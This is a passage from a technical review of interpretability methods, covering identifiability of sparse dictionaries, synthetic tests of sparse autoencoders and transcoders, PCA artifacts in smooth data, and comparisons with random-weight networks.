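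A third theorem allows a specific feature to imply a general one, and says that a large enough dictionary recovers both. This seems to contradict the "dog" and "Labrador" example, but the objectives differ. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active components and assume the limit is generous enough, so merging the two features saves nothing. Even then, the data settle only when each component is active and not its direction. If $c$ never occurs without $p$, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

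$$z_p\, p + z_c\, c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,p + z_c\,(c - \lambda p),$$

where $z_p$ and $z_c$ are the strengths of the two features. Both sides have non-negative coefficients that are non-zero on exactly the same inputs. An analyst who wanted to steer the network by adding the "Labrador" direction would not know whether to add $c$ or $c-\lambda p$.

Peng and colleagues also tested the theory's predictions on two text-embedding models and found that dictionaries of different sizes and from different data shared many components. This supports the idea that the activations themselves have a sparse structure, though it does not verify the theory's assumptions individually.

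### A component can be unique and unused

The theorems so far start from the activations. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, start from the training task. They consider a classifier whose correct label probabilities depend linearly, before a final softmax, on hidden variables $z$ behind the inputs. If the last layer before the readout is wide enough, every optimal network has activations of the form

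$$h(z) = Bz + \nu(z),$$

where the readout ignores $\nu(z)$ completely. If $z$ is also $m$-sparse, and the matrix through which it affects the labels has spark greater than $2m$, then $Bz$ determines $z$. This is a real link between what a network learns and what a sparse dictionary can recover. But it applies to the part of the activation that the readout uses. The other part, $\nu(z)$, may be any function of the hidden variables, because it has no effect on the training loss. A dictionary fitted to the whole of $h$ has to reconstruct it anyway.

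In the earlier two-dimensional example, $h = (10z_1, z_2)$ with output $y = z_2$, uniqueness does little to show which components the output depends on. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are sparse, non-negative and independent, sparse dictionary learning with one active component per input can recover both axes from the inputs where only one variable is nonzero, and there is no other solution. The data determine both components equally well, but the output depends only on the second.

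No theorem about the activation matrix alone can show whether the network uses a component. Suppose two networks are identical up to the layer under study, but the next layer reads a certain component only in the first, because every later weight that would read it in the second is zero. Both networks have the same activation matrix, so any method that uses only this matrix must return the same components for both. A transcoder also uses the layer's output, so it can distinguish networks that differ within that layer, but not networks that differ only after it. Finding out whether a network uses the component requires examining the later weights, or changing the component and measuring the effect on the network's output.

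## Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of the components that an ordinary language model uses, so a decomposition of its activations can't be checked against the right answer. Researchers instead test decomposition methods on activations they generated from directions they chose, or on a small network whose computation they know because they trained it on a simple task or set its weights by hand. They can then compare the components the method finds with the true ones.

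### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each synthetic activation is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is a planted direction, $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and otherwise 0, and $c_i$ is a random positive strength, typically near 1. About 20 features are present at once. The team trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation without the rest. All four had the correct dictionary size and the correct target for the number of active components, neither of which anyone knows for a real model.

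In the first setting, every feature was equally common, with $p_i = 0.00625$. TopK recovered 99.9% of the planted features, while the other three designs recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a learned component with a cosine above 0.8. The three designs that failed to recover the features still explained about 67% of the variance.

In a space this small, explaining 67% of the variance is no evidence that the components are right. By a rough calculation, a dictionary of 3,200 random directions unrelated to the planted ones could explain around 90%, given a good enough search for the coefficients. The random direction closest to a given activation will typically have a cosine of about 0.34 with it, so subtracting the activation's part along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Doing this 20 times leaves $0.88^{20}$, or about 8%. Korznikov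 and colleagues also froze random components in autoencoders for real language models, as a baseline.

The second setting has a long tail of rare features, as real dictionaries seem to. The probabilities $p_i$ run from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. With these probabilities, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. TopK could therefore miss more than half of the features with almost no effect on reconstruction. This hardly matters for describing typical inputs, but it matters to someone searching for a rare and dangerous behaviour, because the dictionary leaves out the rare features. The pattern agrees with Peng and colleagues' theorem, in which the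 recoverable features are the common ones.

It is less clear why TopK did so much better. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its hard limit on active components leaves less room for alternative solutions. But BatchTopK's limit is nearly as hard. It allows an average of 20 active components per input across a batch, and the true number of features also varies between inputs. It would be surprising if this small difference alone explained the gap between 99.9% and almost zero. Training may have got stuck at the kind of poor solutions Tang and colleagues describe, but the experiment does not test this.

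The set-up is also harsh because the features interfere with each other. Measuring an activation along a planted direction gives the strength of that feature plus interference from the 20 or so others, each with a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Together these add an error of about $\sqrt{20}\times 0.1 \approx 0.45$, while a feature that is present has a strength of about 1. With more than 3,000 absent features, several dozen will look as strong as a typical present one by chance. A one-pass encoder therefore can't reliably tell which features are present, even though the codes are unique in principle (random directions in 100 dimensions allow up to 50 active components). Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because theirs leaves out correlations between features. They are right about correlations, but language models also have many more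 dimensions (2,304 in Gemma-2-2B), which makes interference weaker.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them present at once. By the same calculation, the interference is about 0.21, half as much. The features differ in frequency and are correlated. Of the features, 10,880 form trees in which a feature can occur only with its more general parent, and only one child of a parent can occur at a time. The recommended dictionary has 4,096 components. The researchers used F1 to score how well each component detects its best-matching feature. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences that are detected. The best autoencoder design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the right answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the autoencoders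 miss some information that is easy to read from the activations.

Part of that failure comes from the design of the test. A dictionary of 4,096 components is too small to give three quarters of the features their own component, and minimising squared error then favours components that blend several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and regard it as the problem to solve, because the dictionaries for language models are probably also too small.

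They also tried Matching Pursuit, which selects one component at a time and subtracts its contribution before selecting the next, much like the search in the calculation above. It had the highest explained variance of the five designs but recovered features poorly, since a better search makes it easier to reconstruct activations from the wrong components. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell.

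The two teams disagree about which design is best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka first for recovery but did not include plain TopK. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four autoencoders on the same benchmark, and TopK came first again. With 20 active components, the average cosine between a planted feature and its nearest component was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, which came last. The teams measured recovery differently and may also have trained their autoencoders differently, so an analyst should probably not choose an architecture based on either ranking. In both sets of results, explained variance is a poor guide to recovery.

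### Two features that matter equally

Planted activations have no network behind them, so they cannot show how training itself shapes what a decomposition returns. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent properties of a list of 32 binary inputs:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2.$$

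The easy feature is a copy of one input, and the hard feature is whether an odd number of four other inputs are on. The remaining inputs are noise. Each feature has its own output, so the two matter equally to the task. The trained network computes both perfectly on unseen inputs. Yet the easy feature accounts for far more of the variance in the last layer before the outputs.

To see how this can happen, suppose that each feature moves the activation along its own direction:

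$$h = \tfrac12\delta_E\, s_E\, w_E + \tfrac12\delta_H\, s_H\, w_H + \dots,$$

where $s_E$ and $s_H$ are $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the value of the feature, and $\delta_E$ and $\delta_H$ are the gaps between the two positions. If the directions are perpendicular, the output layer can read each feature from the sign of the activation along its direction, whatever the size of the gap. The variance is $\delta^2/4$. If the easy feature's gap is five times as wide, it has 25 times the variance, and the accuracy on both features is still perfect.

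PCA sorts by variance, so it puts the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the first two principal components, they found two clusters separated entirely by the easy feature, which makes the network's computation look simpler than it is. When they kept only those two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one, and it stayed at chance until they kept four. Adding more easy features to the task moved the hard one to later components. Unlike in the earlier example $h = (10z_1, z_2)$, the dominant direction here affects the output, so an analyst who tested it by intervention would get a positive result and might stop before finding the hard feature.

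Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the low-variance direction drives behaviour. They took the average difference between activations with and without a feature and added multiples of it to the activation. Moving along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard answer on every test input and didn't change the easy answer unless the step was extremely large. Moving along the easy feature's direction did the reverse. Flipping the hard answer took a smaller step than flipping the easy one, as the formula predicts, because the distance to cross is $\delta_H$.

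The order of learning explains part of the bias. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's variance keeps growing long afterwards, most noticeably while the network is improving on the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first reduced the difference in variance between the two features but did not eliminate it. The rest of the difference seems to arise because a complicated feature can be computed in many ways. When the researchers counted all the variance due to the four inputs behind the hard feature, not just the variance due to their sum, the difference disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first. Features present in 10% of the data also had less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Part of this difference is expected, because a feature with frequency $p$ and gap $\delta$ has variance $p(1-p)\delta^2$, which for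 the same $\delta$ is $0.09\,\delta^2$ at 10% and $0.25\,\delta^2$ at 50%.

The bias sometimes favours the hard feature. In networks fully trained with Adam (a common training algorithm) and moderate dropout (switching off random neurons during training), the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one. Image classifiers with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour when each picture held a single object, though colour was easier to learn. With three objects, they represented colour more strongly. So an analyst can't correct for the bias by assuming that the small components always represent the harder features.

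Lampinen and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to share the problem because training an autoencoder also minimizes squared error, but they did not test this. The long-tailed experiment supports this expectation only with regard to frequency. The features missing there were also those that contributed little to the total variance.

### A component for a repeated input

PCA and autoencoders can leave out part of what a network uses. A transcoder can also add a computation that the network does not perform, as it did in Olah's absolute-value example. The network computes each $|x_i|$ separately, but the transcoder's extra component for the recurring point $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$ contributes

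$$y \mathrel{+}= p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for instance, this gives exactly $p$ when the input is $p$, because $p \cdot p = 3$. The dictionary still contained the components for the three separate coordinates, but they had rotated slightly, which kept them inactive at $p$.

The transcoder stops matching the network when the input changes. If the first coordinate drops from 1 to 0.5, the network's first three outputs are $(0.5, 1, 1)$, but the component for $p$ produces $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. An analyst who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second output is large because the first input is large.

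Such a component appears only if the point recurs in the transcoder's training data and the training penalizes active components. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether the component formed. This is worrying for language models because their training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences. A language model probably memorizes some of these passages, and a component for the whole passage would then be correct. But the transcoder can develop one whether or not the model has memorized the passage.

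Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Restricted to the first three coordinates, the Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{false}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The outputs at $p$ are identical and the slopes are very different. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this difference to the training loss:

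$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between all entries, which is 6 in this case. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would be very expensive. But if $v$ is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance one, the average of $\lVert (J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}})\,v\rVert^2$ equals the same sum, and each such product is cheap to compute. The penalty makes sense because the Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum of terms, one for each neuron that is on, built from that neuron's input and output weights. It therefore reflects the layer's mechanism but doesn't depend on arbitrary choices like the order of the neurons.

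Adding the penalty removed the component for $p$. The components for the three coordinates were still slightly rotated, so the penalty did not fully fix the decomposition even in this tiny example.

Larger models raise two further problems. First, a transcoder could satisfy the Jacobian penalty by developing components with large weights and very negative biases. These are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty, but their steep slopes can make the Jacobian appear to match. Researchers who defend image classifiers against adversarial attacks call a similar trick gradient masking. Second, superposition makes the Jacobian itself a flawed target. Suppose one feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When the feature is present, the Jacobian contains one strong pattern for it and nine weak ones left over from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder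 that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to reproduce all nine. Olah therefore wants the match to be better but not perfect, and there is no obvious way to know how close it should be.

A comparison of Jacobians in a real model, Gemma 3 4B, gives this concern some support. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in late layers, keeping only an MLP's most active neurons matches its Jacobian at least as well as a trained transcoder does. The transcoder's mismatch is concentrated in components that do not correspond to any single neuron, as we would expect if those components were shortcuts like the one for $p$. But components that stand for features spread over many neurons might also match poorly because of the leftover patterns, so we can't yet tell from this measurement whether the cause is an invented mechanism or superposition.

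### A two-step circuit described as one step

An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce the true output of every layer from that layer's own input, which limits how far its description can depart from what the network computes. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained because its components can also write to later layers. This is useful when several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, because one component can replace a series of near-copies. But an early component can also directly write what a later layer computes from intermediate results, and the description then omits the intermediate step.

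A group of researchers demonstrated this on a network with weights that they had set by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false. The first layer has four neurons,

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

so that $e$ or $f$ equals 1 if the first XOR is true, and $g$ or $h$ equals 1 if the second is. The second layer has one neuron,

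$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both are true. Every quantity has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to confuse matters.

The group trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 components per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight components, all in the first layer, which in effect formed a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four responded when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values. A pair of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, preserved the second step. The second-layer transcoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and was active only when the answer was true.

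The sparsity penalty favours the lookup table because it penalises one component that writes several values less than several components that write one value each. Take the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$. A description that follows the network needs three active components: $e$ and $g$ in the first layer and $i$ in the second. A single cross-layer component that detects this input can write all three values. If the training limits the number of active components, as in TopK, the extra values don't count towards the limit. JumpReLU transcoders usually penalise the length of a component's output as well, but they measure that length after concatenating the outputs for all layers. Writing a value of 1 to three places then adds a penalty of $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$, while three separate components would add 3. For a component that writes equally to all 12 layers of GPT-2, the penalty is about 3.5 instead of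 12.

The trained transcoder did not find the lookup table with the lowest penalty, however. It used about two components per input, whereas a copy of the network's own neurons would average 1.25. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the researchers standardized the activations, so an inactive neuron's target is no longer zero. The penalty favors the shortcut, but the training process may also have contributed to the result.

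One reader of the study objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an input on which the transcoder and the network disagree. Such inputs can be hard to find. Consider the one-step formula

$$i = \sum_{s=\pm1}\ \sum_{t=\pm1} \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big),$$

which uses four components that read only the original inputs. It agrees with the two-step network on all 16 binary inputs and also on every fractional input between $-1$ and $1$. The two separate only outside that range. For $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 0$, the network gives 1 and the formula gives 0. Testing new inputs of a normal size would never reveal the difference.

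An intervention reveals it. Setting $e$ to zero while the input is $(1,-1,1,-1)$ changes the network's answer from 1 to 0. Under the one-step formula, the answer should stay at 1, because the formula doesn't depend on $e$. So even someone who cares only about predictions has a reason to reject the lookup table, if they count predictions about interventions. The researchers replied more generally that two procedures for multiplying numbers, such as repeated addition and the written method taught at school, can agree on every input and still be different procedures.

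The same intervention distinguishes a skipped step from a feature that several layers share. Breaking the connection between the layers should leave the behaviour mostly intact if they merely strengthen one feature, but should make it fail if the later layer transforms what the earlier one computed.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

No one knows the true circuits of a language model, so the evidence there is indirect. The group that built the XOR network trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2, with 10,000 components per layer and 100 million tokens of web text. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active components as later layers. The separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, even though the group trained them jointly too. We would see this difference if early components were doing the work of later layers,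 but also if many features really do persist from the first layer onward, since later layers would then need few components of their own.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Each token had a budget of 360 active components, and training determined how they were divided among the layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 components, many more than its low reconstruction error would justify, and layer 36 received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues explain both numbers by noting that early components can write to later layers using little extra budget. Layer 16, in the middle of the network, received the most components, 14.4. Across layers 5 to 27, the share a layer received had a correlation of 0.85 with the difficulty of reconstructing it. A JumpReLU transcoder, which can also divide its components unevenly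 among layers, peaked in the same layer. The concentration of components in the first layer of GPT-2 is therefore not a general property of cross-layer transcoders, though late layers do seem to rely heavily on components from earlier ones.

The first group used attribution graphs on several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B. These graphs trace how components contribute to one another and to an output. Going layer by layer, the group added up the contributions to the model's top prediction. The total grew steadily through the network with separate transcoders, but almost all of it came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Different teams had trained the two sets of transcoders, so the cross-layer design may not be the only cause of the difference.

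In the most detailed example, the researchers asked how Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Using the separate transcoders, they found two groups of components in late layers. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The second group is not specific to the licence. It was active on 11 of 20 newly written prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers suppressed it moderately, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". In a licence they had made up, the same suppression also shifted the predictions towards participles. On this account, the model applies its general knowledge of grammar and adds a little memorized information about the licence.

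They found no counterpart to the verb components in the cross-layer transcoder. Its components that promote "sell" connected mostly to components in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. An analyst with only this description would conclude that the model had memorized the passage and was looking up the next word. The two accounts lead to different expectations about how the model would handle an unfamiliar licence.

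Another reader pointed out that the example might show only that this cross-layer transcoder missed one feature, and a single case can't rule that out. The researchers also acknowledge that the lookup account could be correct and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the separate transcoders. The steering results make this less likely, because the verb direction has a specific effect on the model in several contexts. But they show only that the model *can* use the direction, which is somewhat weaker than showing that it relies on the direction to complete the licence.

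The researchers thought the most promising remedy was to penalize a component separately for each layer it writes to, so that the penalty is no longer reduced from 12 to 3.5. Someone who had tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active components were distributed over the layers. If that result holds, the reduced penalty isn't the main cause of the uneven distribution. The change also leaves the penalty for activating a second component in place. Limiting components to writing to the next few layers would at least prevent the longest jumps, but nobody in the discussion had tested it.

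### How far toy results carry over

A method's failure in a toy setting is better evidence about other networks than its success. If a transcoder can reconstruct the XOR network perfectly and still omit a step, that one counterexample is enough to show that perfect reconstruction does not prove the steps are right in any network. By contrast, TopK autoencoders recovered planted features almost perfectly, but on activations from Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues found no comparable advantage over versions of the same autoencoder with frozen random parts. They conclude that the synthetic result was an artifact of the simplified set-up.

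Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that synthetic data set a lower bar than language models do. Sparse autoencoders assume that activations are sums of feature directions. An autoencoder that fails when this assumption is true by construction is unlikely to work in a language model, where it may be false. This argument holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real data in other respects, and the interference in the 100-dimensional experiment shows that they can be harder. This is less of a concern for their own benchmark, because it reproduces several patterns already seen in language models, such as Matryoshka autoencoders finding good features despite poor reconstruction and supervised classifiers outperforming sparse autoencoders. But the benchmark's number of features and strength of correlations are guesses, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that real networks may also have kinds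 of structure that nobody has thought to include.

Toy models are probably most useful for testing the measurements that researchers apply to real models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on the synthetic benchmark and checked whether the standard quality scores matched how well they recovered the true features. One score, Spurious Correlation Removal, measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when the analyst removes the components linked to an irrelevant attribute. When Chanin removed many components, the score was negatively correlated with true recovery. When he removed 500 components at a time on Gemma-2-2B, this score and a related one, Targeted Probe Perturbation, got worse as the autoencoders trained for longer. Neither finding depends on the synthetic features being realistic in every detail, and together they are a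 good reason to stop using the two scores.

Toy models provide very little evidence about how common the failures are. Olah repeated one point in 5% of the data, far more often than any passage appears in a normal text collection. The XOR network has only 16 inputs, so a lookup table for them is short. A language model receives so many different inputs that looking up whole inputs would usually take more components than following the computation, except perhaps for memorized passages. The problem could therefore plausibly occur in the licence example, but that example is a poor basis for estimating how often it occurs.

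A more basic difference is that the correct description of the XOR network is the one the researchers wrote down. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to get closer to such a standard by decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations. The pieces must add up to the actual weights, and the output must stay roughly the same when any combination of pieces supposedly unnecessary for an input is removed, even if an adversarial search picks the worst combination. A lookup table for the XOR network would have trouble meeting these conditions, since its second layer has no weights that take $a$, $b$, $c$ or $d$ as input. Methods of this kind have recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, and Bushnaq and colleagues applied theirs to a language model with 67 million parameters. They add in a footnote that calling the pieces the network's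 true mechanisms requires accepting that networks outside toy settings have such mechanisms at all.

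## Comparison with random networks, random dictionaries and structureless data

Even where the true components are unknown, an analyst can build a case that lacks the structure in question, run the same method on it, and see whether the result looks any different. This comparison case is a null model. Suppose a sparse autoencoder scores well on some test, and the analyst would like to conclude that its components reflect something the network learned. By Bayes' rule,

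$$\frac{P(\text{learned}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{not learned}\mid\text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{learned})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{not learned})}\times\frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{not learned})}.$$

A null model estimates $P(\text{score}\mid\text{not learned})$. If networks that have learned nothing score just as well, the ratio $P(\text{score}\mid\text{learned})/P(\text{score}\mid\text{not learned})$ is close to 1, and the score should not change the analyst's mind.

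What a comparison can show depends on what the null model leaves out.

| Null model | What is missing | What is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk or noise in place of activations | anything meaningful in the data | the size of the table, and often its smoothness |
| Network with random weights | the network's training | the text, the architecture and a trained dictionary |
| Dictionary with frozen random parts | some of the dictionary's learning | the text, the trained network and the rest of the dictionary |

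If a random network gets the same score as a trained one, the score does not depend on training, but it may still depend on the text or the architecture.

### Why PCA finds waves in smooth data

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA returns for a sequence of vectors that wanders at random. The walk starts at zero and adds an independent random step each time,

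$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t,$$

for $n$ steps. The steps have mean zero and an average squared length of 1, and the $n$ positions are the rows of the table. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost perpendicular. The positions $x_s$ and $x_t$ have their first $\min(s,t)$ steps in common, so

$$\langle x_s, x_t\rangle \approx \min(s,t).$$

The coefficients that PCA assigns to the rows depend only on these inner products, and nothing random is left in them. Let $u(t)$ be the coefficients of one component along the walk. They must satisfy

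$$\sum_{s}\min(s,t)\,u(s) = \lambda\,u(t) + \text{constant},$$

where $\lambda$ is proportional to the component's variance and the constant comes from subtracting the mean. Going from $t$ to $t+1$ raises $\min(s,t)$ by one for every $s>t$, so taking differences of both sides twice gives

$$-u(t) = \lambda\,\big[u(t+1) - 2u(t) + u(t-1)\big].$$

The curvature of $u$ is proportional to $-u$, which is the defining property of sine and cosine waves. Subtracting the mean also makes the coefficients sum to zero, and this forces the wave to be flat at both ends. The $k$-th component therefore goes through $k$ half-waves:

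$$u_k(t)\propto\cos\frac{\pi k t}{n}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi k}{n}\right)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the first component holds $6/\pi^2$, or about 61%, of the variance, and the $k$-th holds $6/(\pi^2k^2)$. The first two components together hold 76%, and the first twelve hold 95%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched these predictions very closely. The distribution of the steps makes little difference, as long as they vary in many more directions than there are steps.

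A long random walk in 10,000 dimensions has about 76% of its variance in two principal components, so an analyst who saw only the table of positions would probably call it low-dimensional. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the second component plotted against the first is a parabola, which looks as if some process had gone one way, reached a turning point and come back. Every long random walk in a high-dimensional space gives this same parabola. The particular steps only affect which directions in the space the components point in.

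The waves come from smoothness, meaning that neighbouring rows resemble each other more than distant ones. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a walk that loses a fraction $\alpha$ of its distance from the origin at every step. It behaves like the free walk for roughly $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the rows become independent noise and all components have the same expected variance. (Even then the measured variances slope downwards, because a finite sample has chance differences and PCA sorts them.)

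Neuroscientists have met the same problem in recordings from brains. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains one version of it. Suppose that all neurons respond with the same bell-shaped curve $z(t)$, scaled by $a_i$ for neuron $i$ and shifted by a small time $\tau_i$. Then

$$y_i(t) = a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

Without the shifts, the recordings would have one component. The shifts add a second, whose coefficient over time is the slope of the bell, which is positive and then negative. The next term in the expansion adds a third, with coefficient $z''(t)$. In data from a working memory experiment, the second and third components related to the animal's decision closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. These two components are probably artifacts of pooling neurons from different recording sessions.

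In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Maxwell Shinn's study of phantom oscillations, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that slow change over time and space is a nearly universal property of the world. This is why PCA on photographs gives waves. They conclude that any result of dimensionality reduction is "compatible with a large family of potential realities".

The rows of an activation matrix often have a natural order too, such as position in a text or the size of a number. When the activations change gradually along that order, we should expect a wave-shaped component by default, and the informative part is any departure from that default. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein used the weights of the image classifier ResNet-50 at successive training steps as the rows. The component variances mostly matched those of a random walk, but the first was larger than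 expected, especially late in training. A random walk has no preferred direction, so the excess suggests that training kept moving the weights in a consistent direction for long stretches.

### A helix in a network trained on nuclear physics

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, had to decide whether components of this kind were real. They trained small networks to predict measured properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. One property was the binding energy, the energy needed to take a nucleus apart. Each network learns one vector for each proton number and one for each neutron number. In the first three principal components, the vectors for successive numbers lie along a helix, which consists of a steady trend and two waves.

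Their first argument was that the components preserve the network's performance. They kept the first $k$ components at a given layer, set the others to zero, and ran the rest of the network. A relatively small number of components recovered most of the accuracy. This shows that the leading components contain most of what the later layers need. It is weaker evidence that the waves are not artifacts, because artifactual waves could pass the same test. If the vectors drift gradually as the proton number increases, the leading components give each number's approximate position, whatever caused the waves. A network that predicts a mostly smooth quantity needs little more than that.

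The second argument compares the components with the expected artifacts, and it is stronger. Phantom oscillations have a different frequency in each component, and the slower waves have more variance. In one of the nuclear networks, the third component separates even proton numbers from odd ones, which is the fastest alternation possible. There are 118 proton numbers. For a random walk with 118 steps, the formula for $\lambda_k$ gives the fastest wave only about 1/600 of the variance of the third component, so smoothness is not a plausible explanation for the even–odd split. A helix also requires two waves with the same frequency, a quarter of a period apart, while the components of a random walk all have different frequencies. (This second point is less secure, because Kitouni and colleagues fitted their helix only to the part of the plot that looked most like one.)

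The most convincing evidence came from changing what the networks had to predict. The helix appeared only when the network learned to predict binding energy. The even–odd split was clearest in networks that predicted separation energies, the energies needed to remove particles from the nucleus. Networks that only had to output the proton and neutron numbers developed no particularly interesting structure. The inputs had the same natural order in every case, so the order alone cannot have produced the helix.

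Kitouni and colleagues also stretched the fitted helix along its axis, which shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant, and widened it, which made the curve of predictions bend down more sharply. They relate both effects to terms in a standard formula for binding energy.

In a later layer, they searched for components that resembled terms from nuclear theory and found several striking matches, some more informative than others. The first component resembles the formula's largest term, which grows with the size of the nucleus, but PCA would put a steady trend first in many smooth data sets. Another component has a staircase pattern that resembles a correction from the shell model, a more detailed theory of the nucleus, and this match is harder to explain away. Because the researchers chose the best matches from many possible pairs, it would help to know how good the best match would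 be for random smooth components.

### Networks with random weights

The most common evidence that a sparse autoencoder's component means something is that someone can describe it. Because dictionaries have tens of thousands of components, researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scores for these descriptions drop when the network has not been trained.

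They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared the trained model with several others:

- the model at initialization, before its first training step (the developers of Pythia published these weights);
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back left in place;
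- a noise control, which keeps all the trained weights but replaces each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurs.

The second and third keep the scale of the trained weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. On each model, Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 64 times as many components as dimensions and 32 active at a time, then sampled 100 components from each dictionary. A language model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each component based on texts where the component was active. Given texts with some tokens highlighted, it then judged from the description whether those tokens were the ones on which the component was active. The score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the language model ranks a correctly highlighted text above an incorrectly highlighted one. Random guessing would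 score 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest model, where the random networks scored relatively low. Reconstruction measures such as explained variance were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. The noise control shows that components can fail the test and that the judge was not just approving every description.

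It also suggests that a component can pass only if it has a consistent vector to respond to. In a random network, the token "papers" still enters as the same vector every time. Each layer adds to the residual stream and has not been trained to remove anything, so much of that vector is still present many layers later. A dictionary can devote a component to it, and such a component is easy to describe. In the noise control, "papers" has a different vector each time, so no component can respond to it consistently.

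Heap and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. If the inputs are sparse sums of feature directions, $x = Dz$, and a layer multiplies them by any matrix $W$, then

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

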